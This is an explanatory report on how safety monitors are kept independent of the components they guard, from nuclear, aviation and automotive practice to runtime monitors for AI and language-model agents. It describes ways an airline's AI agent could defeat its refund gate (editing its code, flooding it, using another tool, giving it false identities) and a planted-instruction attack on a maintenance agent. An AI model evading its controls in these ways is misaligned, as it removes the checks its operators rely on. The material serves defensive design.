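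Operators may use ordinary computer workstations to control safety equipment, but only through a priority module. If the workstation sends a command to open a valve and the safety system sends one to close it, the module passes on the command that leads to the safe state. The workstation can't suppress a safety function. It can bypass one only when the affected division has itself determined that the bypass is acceptable.

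A priority module should be simple enough to test with every possible combination of inputs, and with every sequence of inputs if its response depends on past events. A module with ten on-off inputs and no memory needs 1,024 tests. If engineers test the module completely, they don't have to validate the design tools that produced it. Complete testing could also help an airline that uses a language model to write a very small gate, although it only helps if someone knows the right answer for each case.

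Some valves have no single safe state. A valve in a backup water line may need to be open in one emergency and closed in another. Under ISG-04, the applicant should explain the proposed ranking of commands in detail, and the NRC's reviewer refers it to experts on the systems involved. The module then applies the ranking without further judgement.

### The 2023 nuclear guidance

The NRC has since closed ISG-04 and incorporated its guidance into Regulatory Guide 1.152. Revision 4 of that guide, *Criteria for Programmable Digital Devices in Safety-Related Systems of Nuclear Power Plants* (July 2023), endorses an industry standard, IEEE 7-4.3.2-2016, with some exceptions and clarifications. Plant owners don't have to follow the guide, but the NRC's staff will accept it as one way to satisfy the regulations.

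The draft that the NRC published for comment in February 2023 takes most of its rules on independence from the IEEE standard. It doesn't restate the rules on outside information and separate communications processors. In *Proposed Draft Regulatory Guide 1.152, Revision 4* (2022), the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards explained that the guide adds the applicable ISG-04 guidance on independence that the standard had not incorporated.

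One of those additions is narrower than the original. ISG-04 said that nothing outside a division should be able to send software instructions to a safety processor while its safety functions are in service. The draft applies this only to instructions that could adversely affect the processor's functionality, so someone has to judge which instructions are harmless. It keeps the rule that no message may send the processor to a different set of instructions.

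Under the draft's remedy for the problem that affected Magellan, a watchdog should be independent of the processor it monitors. When it detects a failure, it should put the output into a safe state without that processor's help. The committee also wanted the guide to strongly discourage active virus detection that could stop safety software from running. The draft advises against building security features directly into the safety system.

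The NRC still relies on these rules. Its draft *Guidance for the Power, Instrumentation, and Control Portions of Safety Systems* (December 2025) refers designers to Regulatory Guide 1.152 for independence in data communication. The draft warns that hazards from data links can be harder to identify because the connected systems are complex.

### Five ways to defeat a control

Across these fields, the rules address five ways a component can defeat its control. For example, an airline's agent could corrupt its gate by editing the code, or starve it by sending so many calls that the gate times out and the harness lets calls through unchecked. The agent could bypass the gate by using a general database tool, or mislead it by supplying a false passenger identity. The agent and the gate could also fail together because both read the same wrong fare.

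Partitioning in aircraft mainly prevents corruption and starvation. It doesn't block a false reading that arrives in the right buffer at the right time, so the receiving software has to be able to handle one. The nuclear rules protect most strongly against misleading data because they require each channel to work without outside information. A gate for an agent can't be that isolated, since it has to read the proposed call, but it can take every other fact from a source that the agent doesn't control.

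| What the component must not do to its control | Aircraft | Cars | Process plants | Nuclear reactors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupt it | Change another partition's code or data | Cause a dangerous failure by overwriting memory | Change the safety system's program from the control system | Alter a division's software while it is operating |
| Starve it | Use processor time outside its own slot | Cause a dangerous failure by blocking or delaying execution | Prevent a shutdown through a fault in the connection | Delay the safety function with interrupts, acknowledgements or heavy traffic |
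| Bypass it | Command another partition's devices | Keep the motor running after the monitor disconnects it, if the requirement is decomposed | Use a bypass without authorised access | Suppress a safety function, or bypass it without the division's own permission |
| Mislead it | Partitioning does not prevent this, so the receiver must tolerate any value | Cause a dangerous failure through lost, late or corrupted messages | Share a sensor whose failure both creates and hides the danger, unless analysis shows the risk is acceptable | Make a channel depend on outside information, except for voting |
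| Fail with it | Disable the monitor through the same failure that creates the hazard | Share a cause of dangerous failure, if the requirement is decomposed | Share causes of failure that are too likely for the required level of safety | Defeat redundant divisions through a common fault that the design has not addressed |

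## Does separation make systems safer, and by how much?

Fields that certify systems for safety spend heavily on separation, but they don't measure its benefit by experiment, since that would mean running, for example, a reactor without a shutdown system. The evidence comes mainly from accidents in which a control was missing, switched off or wrong. Probability theory also sets a limit on how often a system and its control can fail together.

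### A radiation machine that checked itself

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine that treated patients with electron or X-ray beams. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, killing some patients and seriously injuring others (Leveson and Turner, 1993, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*).

According to Computing Cases' *System Safety*, software in the earlier Therac-6 and Therac-20 mainly made a hand-operated machine more convenient. The manufacturer, AECL, put software in full control of the Therac-25. It also replaced many of the hardware interlocks, which physically prevent the beam from starting in an unsafe state, with software checks.

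The Therac-20 had the same software error that Leveson and Turner connect with the Therac-25 deaths in Tyler, Texas, but its interlocks limited the consequences. This is close to a natural experiment, though the two machines also differed in how much the software controlled. Leveson and Turner warn against blaming any single cause. AECL engineered the software poorly and was slow to investigate reports, and fixing each flaw as it appeared didn't make the Therac-25 safe.

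The accidents also show that a separate sensor isn't always enough. The Therac-25 had ion chambers to measure the dose, but the intense beam saturated them, so they indicated a low dose. The machine therefore couldn't detect the overdose, and it showed the operators false information.

In 1987 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) concluded that software alone could not assure safe operation. AECL then added a hardware circuit that stops the beam after one pulse if it detects an unsafe level of radiation. An FDA official wrote that the agency couldn't be certain it had found every dangerous software fault, but was confident that the new hardware and software protections would prevent catastrophic results. A separate control can protect against faults that nobody has found because it responds to the dangerous output, whatever fault caused it.

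Even a hardware backup may not be separate from software. In *The Therac-25*, a look back after 30 years, Leveson noted that software often controls the hardware backups engineers still use.

### Emergency braking that was switched off

On 18 March 2018 a test car run by Uber's self-driving division killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo XC90, had its own automatic emergency braking, but this switched off whenever Uber's driving system was in control. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its investigation as *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

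Uber's system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or other. Each change discarded her movement history, so the system couldn't predict her path. It detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and then, by design, suppressed its response for one second. After that second, avoiding her still required harder braking than the design allowed. The system sounded an alert and began to plan a gradual slowdown, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

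Fox Business' *Uber Arizona fatality* reported that Uber had told investigators it disabled emergency braking while the car was under computer control, to reduce the potential for erratic driving. That left the human operator as the last safeguard, and she spent most of the final six seconds before the crash looking down towards where she had put her phone.

Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement with its own braking system active. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These results suggest a large benefit, but they come from the system's manufacturer, and the simulation assumed the sensors worked ideally. It also didn't measure how often the two systems would have interfered with each other.

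The companies said they did not run both systems at once because the two would interfere with each other. Their radars used the same frequencies, and the car's brake module had no rule for which system should take priority if both sent commands. A nuclear plant would handle conflicting commands with a priority module. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking available while its own system was driving.

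The NTSB found that switching off Volvo's systems without fully replacing them had "removed a layer of safety redundancy", but it identified the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and doing too little about their tendency to trust the automation.

### Flight protection that acted on false data

A working separate control would probably have reduced the harm in the Therac-25 and Tempe accidents, but on Qantas Flight 72 a protective function caused the harm. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report *In-flight upset* (2011) describes the accident, which happened on 7 October 2008 while the Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet.

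If the angle between an aircraft's wings and the oncoming air becomes too large, the aircraft can stall. The A330's flight control computers measure this angle with three separate units and can push the nose down when it gets too high. The protection failed in four steps:

1. One unit began sending brief false readings, or spikes.
2. When a spike disagreed with the other two units, the computers correctly ignored it and used a stored value for 1.2 seconds.
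3. Another spike was present when the 1.2 seconds ended. The computers accepted it and averaged the false reading of 50.6° with a correct one of 2.3°, which gave about 26°.
4. Two protective mechanisms responded to this figure by moving the elevators, the control surfaces on the tail, to push the nose down. For about 1.8 seconds the pilots' controls had no effect on the aircraft's pitch.

The dive injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew members.

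Each flight control computer had a monitor channel that recalculated the elevator position and compared it with the actual one. According to the ATSB, the monitor detected a discrepancy only because the two channels had sampled the data at slightly different times. The computer then gave up control of the elevators, but the nose had already dropped. The backup computers protected against one computer breaking, but they all processed the data the same way and so shared the same flaw. The one that took over commanded a second, milder dive less than three minutes later.

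Flight 72 doesn't show that automatic protection does more harm than good. It was the only known case of this flaw affecting a flight path in over 28 million flight hours, and that figure doesn't include any stalls the protection prevented. The designers had also limited when the protection could act, so the spikes could not have caused a dive close to the ground. Airbus later changed the method so that false data from one unit can't affect it.

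A much simpler control, the seat belt, worked that day. It protects people whatever causes the aircraft to dive. At least 60 passengers were seated with their belts unfastened, and people not wearing belts had substantially more injuries, and worse ones.

### Two fallible programs fail together

Flight 72's computers shared a flaw because they used the same method. Having separate teams write different programs for the same job might seem to avoid this. If two programs each fail on one input in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both will fail on only one input in a million.

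*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Working without discussing the task with each other, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared their answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

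The versions were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 gave the right answer more than 99.9% of the time. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates that if failures were independent, two or more versions would have failed on the same input about 127 times. This actually happened 1,255 times, and eight versions failed together on two inputs.

The students had made similar mistakes. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either 0° or 180°, and more than one student forgot one of these cases. This mistake caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another, and whenever the second version failed, so did the first. Versions from different universities also failed on the same inputs, so a shared teacher couldn't explain these failures.

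Some inputs are simply harder than others. As an invented example, suppose 1% of inputs are hard, two programs each fail on a tenth of those, and neither ever fails on the rest. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000. But both fail on 1% × 10% × 10% of inputs, or one in 10,000, which is 100 times as often as independence predicts. In general, if θ_A and θ_B are the chances that each program fails on a given input, the chance that both fail on a random input is

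P(A fails) × P(B fails) + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance term is positive when the same inputs are hard for both programs. Engineers rarely know its size. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability life-critical systems need.

Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to one problem and to programs of 327 to 1,004 lines. They said that multiple versions may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that they are useless.

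AI coding agents show the same pattern. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs that five agent systems wrote in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected. Many of the programs contained the same geometrical mistake about the smallest circle that encloses three points, and changing the language or the agent didn't reliably prevent it.

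Taking a majority vote among three programs still helped. Ron and colleagues tried every group of three, and the average fell from 387 failures per million inputs for single programs to 131 for the groups. But one very poor program caused more than half of the individual failures, and the other two programs in a group can easily outvote it. Voting can't correct a mistake that two of the three share, and the worst groups still failed 419 times per million inputs. An airline that had three agents write its refund gate could expect some benefit, but it couldn't calculate the combined failure rate by multiplying the individual rates.

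### One channel simple enough to be perfect

The covariance term disappears if one of the two programs, or channels, is simple enough that it may have no dangerous faults. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) developed this idea in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, starting from the assessment of the Sizewell B nuclear plant in the UK. The plant has two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for a credible claim that it contains no faults. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler.

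Let A be the complex channel and B the simple one. A demand is an occasion when the system must act. Channel B is perfect if it would never fail dangerously, however long it ran. Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a random demand, and p_B the probability that B is imperfect. Then

P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect)
= P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)
= p_A × p_B.

The first line holds because B can fail only if it is imperfect. It can overstate the risk, because it counts an imperfect B as failing every time A does. The second line multiplies the probabilities because B's perfection doesn't depend on which demand arrives. A hard demand can make two fallible channels more likely to fail together, but it can't introduce a fault into B.

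Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, explain this with two urns. One contains all the demands that might arise, and the other all the programs that B's developers might have written. The draw from the first urn doesn't affect the draw from the second.

Take p_A = 0.001 and p_B = 0.01. The chance that both channels fail is at most 0.00001, or one in 100,000 demands. Littlewood and Rushby then add a probability C for faults that would defeat both channels, such as a misunderstood safety requirement or a shared sensor:

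P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B.

With C also at 0.00001, the limit is about 0.00002, or one failure in 50,000 demands. If p_A and p_B both fell to 0.0001, their product would be one in 100 million, but the total would still be about one in 100,000 because of C. Beyond a certain point, improving the channels hardly helps unless the engineers can also rule out common faults.

AECL's safety claims show what can happen when a calculation leaves out such faults. After one Therac-25 accident, the company changed a switch that it suspected and claimed the machine was now safer by five orders of magnitude, but more overdoses followed. Leveson and Turner suggest that AECL may have multiplied the switch's failure probability by those of the other interlocks, which would have left out the software.

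### Beliefs about the two channels can be linked

An assessor has to estimate p_A and p_B, and the two estimates may depend on each other. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 90% chance that the developers understood the problem. If they did, p_A = 0.001 and p_B = 0.01. If they didn't, p_A = 0.01 and p_B = 0.5. The correct calculation multiplies p_A by p_B within each case and then averages the results, which gives about 0.00051. Averaging first gives 0.0019 and 0.059, and their product is about 0.00011, less than a quarter of the correct figure.

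Littlewood and Rushby recognised this problem and argued that only worries about common faults should link the two estimates, so the assessor could include the whole link in C. They thought that learning that some demands are hard for A shouldn't affect confidence in B's perfection. Zhao and colleagues, who include Littlewood, are less confident, because seeing A fail may suggest that the whole problem is difficult, which would also make a fault in B more likely.

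One solution, which works even if the estimates are linked, is to multiply the claimed upper limits and add the doubts. If an assessor is 95% confident that p_A is below 0.0001 and 90% confident that p_B is too, the doubts add up to 15%, so the assessor can be at least 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below one in 100 million. This method gives a level of confidence but not the average failure probability.

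Perfection is also hard to establish by testing. Zhao and colleagues note that a long run without failures could mean that B is perfect, or only that it fails extremely rarely. They therefore call a channel quasi-perfect if its failure probability is at most some tiny number ε. If p_B is now the chance that B isn't quasi-perfect, the limit becomes

p_A × p_B + ε × (1 − p_B).

For a reactor that expects 100 demands in its lifetime, an ε of about 0.0001 gives a 99% chance of no failures in B.

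### Monitors that act when they shouldn't

A backup that can shut a system down can also shut it down by mistake. The p_A × p_B limit doesn't cover this harm, so Littlewood and Rushby analyse it separately for systems in which a simple monitor watches a complex channel. They bound two rates:

- Missed dangers: M₁ + F_A × P₁
- False activations: M₂ + F_B × P₂

Here F_A is the rate at which the complex channel becomes dangerous, and P₁ is the probability that the monitor is imperfect at detecting this. P₂ is the probability that the monitor has a fault that makes it act wrongly, and F_B is how often it would act wrongly if it had such a fault. M₁ and M₂ cover failures in anything the two channels share, such as sensors.

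If P₁ is 0.001, the monitor reduces the rate of dangerous failures about a thousandfold, apart from those in M₁. The complex channel does not reduce false activations, because the monitor alone causes them. If false activations could be very harmful, Littlewood and Rushby suggest that P₂ may have to be as low as one in a million. P₂ could be higher if testing showed that F_B is small.

A monitor that works exactly as specified can still act at the wrong time if its rule is a poor indicator of danger. On 12 May 1997, American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, stalled repeatedly. A monitor on the aircraft was designed to treat any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as false data from a faulty data bus. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset, as specified, and the pilots' main instrument displays went blank while they were trying to recover.

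Trying to prevent false alarms can also weaken a control. In February 2005 two engines on an Airbus A340 ran out of fuel over Europe, although other tanks held plenty. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the warning computer ignored its alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably did this to avoid false alarms, because the main computers normally had better information. One of those computers was calculating correct commands but couldn't send them. The warning computer didn't count this as a failure, so it ignored the alarm. Uber's one-second delay in Tempe was a similar compromise.

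Littlewood and Rushby recommend monitoring something closer to the actual danger. For the A340, a monitor could have checked how the fuel was distributed between tanks, which would have given an earlier warning with little risk of a false alarm.

### The formula applied to a refund gate

The airline's agent resembles channel A, and its refund gate resembles channel B. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose passengers request 100,000 refunds a year that the rules forbid, and the model proposes the refund in 1% of these cases. The airline thinks there is a 2% chance that the gate is imperfect and a 0.1% chance of a common fault that would let every forbidden refund through. The table gives the expected number of forbidden refunds issued in a year.

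| System | Without common faults | With a 0.1% chance of a common fault |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 1,000 | 1,099 |
| Model and gate | At most 20 | At most 120 |
| Model ten times as reliable, and gate | At most 2 | At most 102 |

The figure of 20 is an average over the airline's uncertainty about the gate, not a forecast for a typical year. There is a 98% chance that the gate stops every forbidden refund and a 2% chance that it has a fault that could let through as many as 1,000. Once common faults are included, making the model ten times as reliable reduces the total only from 120 to 102.

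The gate can also refuse refunds that passengers are owed. Suppose passengers make 900,000 legitimate requests a year, and there is a 5% chance that the gate has a fault that makes it refuse 2% of them. The expected number of wrong refusals is then 900 a year. The gate would also prevent about 980 forbidden refunds, so its value depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. The baggage gate in the airline experiment did much worse, since nearly all its refusals were wrong.

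The 0.1% for common faults has to cover three assumptions, and an ordinary airline may find it hard to justify such a low number:

- **The rule is the right one.** A gate that perfectly enforces a misread policy fails in the same way as the monitor on Flight 903.
- **The gate sees every call.** Even a perfect gate can't stop payments that bypass it.
- **The gate's inputs are true.** A wrong fare record can mislead the model and the gate together, just as a false angle misled Flight 72's computers.

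If the chance of a common fault were 1%, such faults alone could cause 1,000 forbidden refunds a year, and improving the gate's code would not reduce that number.

The formula also assumes that requests arrive at random, but an attacker chooses them. Someone who has found a fault in the gate will send requests that exploit it, so the model's failures and the gate's are no longer independent. The airline can allow for this by assuming that an attacker can make the model propose anything, which sets p_A to 1. Apart from common faults, the limit is then p_B, the 2% chance that the gate is imperfect, however reliable the model is.

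## How do certifiers treat components that learn?

Littlewood and Rushby's limit on joint failures depends on one channel being simple enough that it might be free of faults. Nobody can make that claim for a learned component, such as a neural network that finds a runway in a camera image. Engineers choose the network's structure and training examples, and a training program then adjusts thousands or millions of numbers, called weights, until the outputs fit the examples. Certifiers have so far kept such components out of the most critical functions. Elsewhere, engineers can surround them with conventional software that overrides their outputs.

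### Why the usual evidence is missing

Under DO-178C, developers trace each requirement to the code that implements it. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that people can't interpret a network's weights, so nobody can find the ones that implement "detect a runway three miles away". For the same reason, an auditor can't read the weights to look for behaviour that nobody asked for.

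The usual measures of test coverage also fail for neural networks. The Level A tests for the airline's gate are informative because each condition in the code can change the verdict by itself. In a neural network, every neuron takes part to some degree in processing every input, so a single test can reach 100% coverage. Testing every input is impossible, because even a 100-by-100-pixel greyscale image with 256 shades has more than 10^24,000 possible versions.

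Pai (2025) explains in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* that a trained network that has stopped learning can be deterministic, meaning it gives the same answer to the same image every time, but that answer may be wrong. Pai therefore defines the chance of failure as the total probability of the inputs that the network gets wrong. The result depends on how often each input occurs, so a network that meets its target at one airport may miss it at a foggier one.

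Pai's example is a network that looks for No Entry signs while an aircraft taxis. Ordinary code confirms a sign when the network detects it in enough of 12 images, and the target is to miss no more than 2 signs in 10,000. Suppose the network misses the sign in 10% of images and the code requires six detections. If the misses were independent, the code would fail to confirm about 5 signs in 100,000, well within the target. But consecutive images look alike, and glare that hides the sign in one will probably hide it in the next. In the extreme case, where the network misses a sign in all 12 images or in none, the system misses 10% of signs.

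### A simple controller behind a complex one

Runtime assurance accepts that the complex controller may fail and pairs it with something simpler. Lui Sha set out the best-known version, called Simplex, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, a paper that Sha co-wrote, describe how it works:

1. The complex controller, which may be a neural network, proposes a command.
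2. A monitor that engineers have verified checks whether the command is safe.
3. If it is, the system carries it out.
4. If not, a simple, verified fallback controller takes over.

The airline's gate can reject a refund without changing anything, but a moving vehicle keeps moving when a monitor rejects a command, so a fallback has to steer or brake. The monitor must also act early enough for the fallback to succeed. Bansal and colleagues express this as a set of recoverable states. The system must start in the set, and from every state in it, the fallback must have a safe action that keeps the system in the set. By induction, the system stays recoverable as long as the monitor's assumptions hold.

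Pai's taxiing aircraft shows how to work out when to switch. It travels at up to 30 knots, or 15.4 metres per second, and can brake at 6 metres per second squared. Let v be its speed, a its braking rate, and T the time that passes before the brakes act. To stop before a line at distance d, it needs

d ≥ vT + v²/2a.

The first row of the table uses Pai's figures, with a pilot who takes 3 seconds to react. The other rows vary them.

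| Case | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 knots, pilot reacts in 3 seconds | 46.3 m | 19.8 m | 66.1 m |
| 30 knots, automatic braking in 0.5 seconds | 7.7 m | 19.8 m | 27.6 m |
| 60 knots, pilot reacts in 3 seconds | 92.6 m | 79.4 m | 172.0 m |
| 30 knots, pilot, half the braking rate | 46.3 m | 39.7 m | 86.0 m |

The system must detect a sign from 85 metres away. On dry tarmac, this leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, to examine the images and warn the pilot. On a slippery surface that halves the braking rate, the aircraft needs 86 metres, so even an instant warning at 85 metres would come too late. A monitor whose proof is based on dry tarmac therefore has to detect when the surface is wet or assume that it is.

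The monitor also has to allow for the worst command the controller could give between checks. If the aircraft can accelerate at 2 metres per second squared during the half-second before automatic braking, it needs another 3 metres. Switching earlier is safer but interrupts the complex controller more often.

The monitor also needs evidence that it works correctly. NASA engineers write monitors in a language called Copilot, which a compiler translates into C. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that tries to prove, for each monitor, that the C code gives the same outputs as the Copilot original. The tool exposed several bugs in the compiler, including one that made a function return 1 instead of 0 when its input was zero.

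### Acting when the controller does nothing

A safety kernel can't make a program do something useful, but a fallback can take some actions in the program's place. If the taxiing controller freezes, the monitor can treat the missing command as a fault and apply the brakes. This works because the right action is simple and known in advance.

US Air Force F-16s use the same principle with a human pilot in place of the complex controller. Their Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. It waits until almost the last moment to act so that it doesn't interfere with deliberate low flying. If the pilot still hasn't pulled up, the system rolls the aircraft upright, climbs, and gives back control. It can save a pilot who has lost consciousness in a hard turn. The Air Force began using the system in 2014 and credits it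 with saving more than ten pilots.

ASTM F3269, an aviation practice standard first published in 2017, sets out the general method. An aircraft may use a complex function that developers can't fully assure by conventional means if a monitor and one or more recovery functions keep the function's behaviour within safe limits. Developers then mainly have to prove that the monitor, the recovery functions and the switch that activates them work.

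Similarly, the airline could have ordinary code pay the refund for a cancelled flight if the agent hasn't done so within seven days. If the amount is in dispute, the code can only pass the case to staff.

### When a monitor may use learned outputs

Simple monitors tend to intervene too often. In Perception Simplex, an earlier design by Bansal and co-authors, a self-driving car's monitor uses lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Its method provably detects any obstacle above a certain height at a given distance, which sets a maximum safe speed. If the neural network misses an obstacle, the monitor stops the car. But the monitor can't determine which lane the obstacle is in, so it also stops the car for vehicles parked safely to one side.

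Synergistic Simplex gives the monitor the network's estimate of the lane boundaries. According to Bansal and colleagues, ISO 26262 and DO-178C don't allow a safety layer to rely on such unverifiable information. They argue that using it is acceptable when the learned function is independent of the one the monitor protects, meaning that neither depends on the other's output. Lane detection and obstacle detection meet this condition. The monitor must not use a learned function that feeds into obstacle detection, because one error could then make both the detector and the monitor fail.

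Bansal and colleagues tested the designs in a driving simulator. They made the network miss a parked obstacle and ran each design ten times in each situation.

| Design | Collisions, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed, obstacle in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

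The monitor can also send information about the obstacle back to the planner, which can then propose a new route before the fallback takes over. In a separate simulation with a planner that could use this information, the car completed 29 of 39 routes with an obstacle in its lane.

The safety guarantee assumes that obstacles don't move towards the car, that the sensors work and that lane detection is correct. If lane and obstacle detection both fail, Synergistic Simplex is riskier than its predecessor. Let f₁ be the chance that a lane error causes a failure directly, f₂ the chance that an obstacle error does so when nothing stops it, and f₃ the chance that the lane error misleads the monitor. The chance of failure is then f₁ for Perception Simplex, but

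f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃

for Synergistic Simplex. With invented values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, the chance rises from 10% to 28%. Without a monitor it would be 55%.

Bansal and colleagues treat this case as outside the guarantee of either design. But it may not be rare, because both functions use the same camera and lidar data, and glare or heavy rain could affect both. In ISO 26262's terms, their condition is closer to freedom from interference than to independence, because it doesn't rule out a common cause.

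### Three monitors for a runway detector

Some monitors try to recognise when a network is likely to be wrong, without an independent way to do its job. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested three on a network that locates the runway in images from a landing aircraft:

- The position monitor rejects images taken when the aircraft's position or angle is outside the range the system was designed for.
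- The appearance monitor measures properties such as brightness and rejects images unlike those in the training set.
- The internal monitor compares values inside the network with those it produced during correct detections.

The test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that weren't in the training set. The first three columns of figures are shares of all images. The last column, calculated from them, gives the error rate among the images each monitor accepted.

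| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected | Error rate after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Position | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Appearance | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Internal | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together the monitors caught nearly half of the errors (9.7% of all images), but they rejected 40.8% of images to do so. Rejecting the same number at random would have caught errors in 8.2% of images. The position monitor rejects some correct results by design, because it enforces the system's operating limits even when the network is right. Dario and colleagues still conclude that monitors with such high rates of wrong rejection aren't ready for safety-critical systems.

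The appearance monitor did much better on some deliberately damaged images. With the strongest random noise, the network failed on 81.6% of images. The appearance monitor rejected all of them, while the internal monitor caught failures in only 4.7% of images. But with a moderate frosted-glass blur, the network failed on 38.6% of images, and the appearance monitor caught only 6.0%.

An average error rate can also hide the conditions in which a network is dangerous. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) keeps a separate reliability estimate for each combination of conditions, such as rain, wind and time of day. The data for these estimates can come from normal operation, as long as a safety envelope prevents the network's mistakes from doing harm. An airline could likewise record what its agent proposes and what the gate rejects to learn which kinds of request the model handles badly.

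### Where the rules stand in December 2026

The European aviation regulator, EASA, sorts AI systems by how much control people keep, from Level 1 systems, which assist a person, to Level 3 systems, which may run with little or no human intervention. These levels are separate from DO-178C's Levels A to E. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will initially accept learned components only below Levels A and B, and only if they learn before deployment from labelled examples. A learned component doesn't qualify for a lower level just because it's part of a larger system. The developer must freeze the model before use and show that moving it to the aircraft's computer doesn't degrade its behaviour. If nobody can fully explain the model's logic, EASA expects other safety measures to cover the remaining risk.

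EASA published the second issue of this guidance in March 2024. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue, which adds Level 3 systems and reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding good results. Comments closed on 12 August. Formal rules are at an earlier stage. EASA proposed detailed specifications in November 2025 (NPA 2025-07) and planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply them to particular areas of aviation. According to Unmanned Airspace, the first proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning, and EASA intends to add generative AI later.

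SAE International and EUROCAE, two standards bodies, are writing a joint standard for learned components in aviation. According to their presentation of the draft, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first edition covers only models that learn from labelled examples and don't change in use. Developers can't use the standard if the safety assessment requires an assurance level above C for the learned component. They must draw a boundary around that component, and conventional standards still apply to the software and hardware outside it. For a more dangerous function, they would have to design the system so that a conventional component, such as a monitor, meets the higher level.

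The committee received about 1,800 comments in the first SAE ballot and aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. The working group's EUROCAE status page, *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft due on 31 December 2026. A report on reinforcement learning is due in mid-2027.

The US regulator, the FAA, has started with individual applications. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe one from Collins Aerospace, a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, so the function is only Level D. The FAA and Collins agreed on what evidence would satisfy the existing regulations.

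ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends the safety framework for cars to cover AI. It allows learned components in safety-related functions, but the developer must argue that they are safe enough, with evidence about the training data, the system's architecture and its performance on the road. The architecture can include redundant components and monitors.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, also from 2024, applies to functional safety in general. It describes how developers could use AI inside a safety function, alongside one, or to develop one, and how conventional components could supervise the AI. As a technical report, it sets no requirements. ISO and IEC have been developing a successor, TS 22440, to set them.

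None of these documents offers a way to certify a language model for a safety function. The first edition of the SAE and EUROCAE standard excludes reinforcement learning, which developers commonly use to train language models. It also leaves out information security, so it wouldn't address prompt injection. The two ISO documents cover AI in general. EASA (2026) listed language models among the emerging technologies for discussion at its AI Days event in September.

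The same paper gives a principle that could already apply to language models that aviation organisations use as tools. A tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but if a safety-related activity relies on unverified output, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk.

### A physical monitor for a maintenance agent

*ConfGuard* applies runtime assurance to a language-model agent that schedules maintenance. The agent reads an estimate of how many more cycles a machine can run, consults manuals and writes work orders. An attacker can plant instructions in a manual or alter the sensor readings used to make the estimate. The system has a separate check for each attack.

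The first check relies on the fact that, without repairs, a machine's remaining life can't rise, and each cycle of use reduces it by at most one cycle. The monitor compares each new estimate with the last 30 it accepted for that machine. If the new estimate is too far above or below what those 30 imply, a person takes over. The developers set the tolerance using histories of undamaged data, so that on average the monitor should interrupt no more than 5% of normal readings.

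The second check turns the estimate into a range and works out how urgent the maintenance is:

- If the top of the range is below 25 cycles, the machine needs maintenance now.
- If the bottom is above 60, it needs no action.
- Otherwise, someone should inspect it.

Suppose a planted bulletin persuades the agent to order immediate maintenance for a machine with an estimate of 70 cycles and a range of 42 to 98. The agent reports the 70 correctly, so checking that number would not catch the bad order. The monitor rejects the order because the range requires an inspection. The agent gets one more attempt before the case goes to a person.

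The developers tested the system on simulated jet engine data with Qwen3-14B, a small open-weight model. The table shows how often attacks succeeded.

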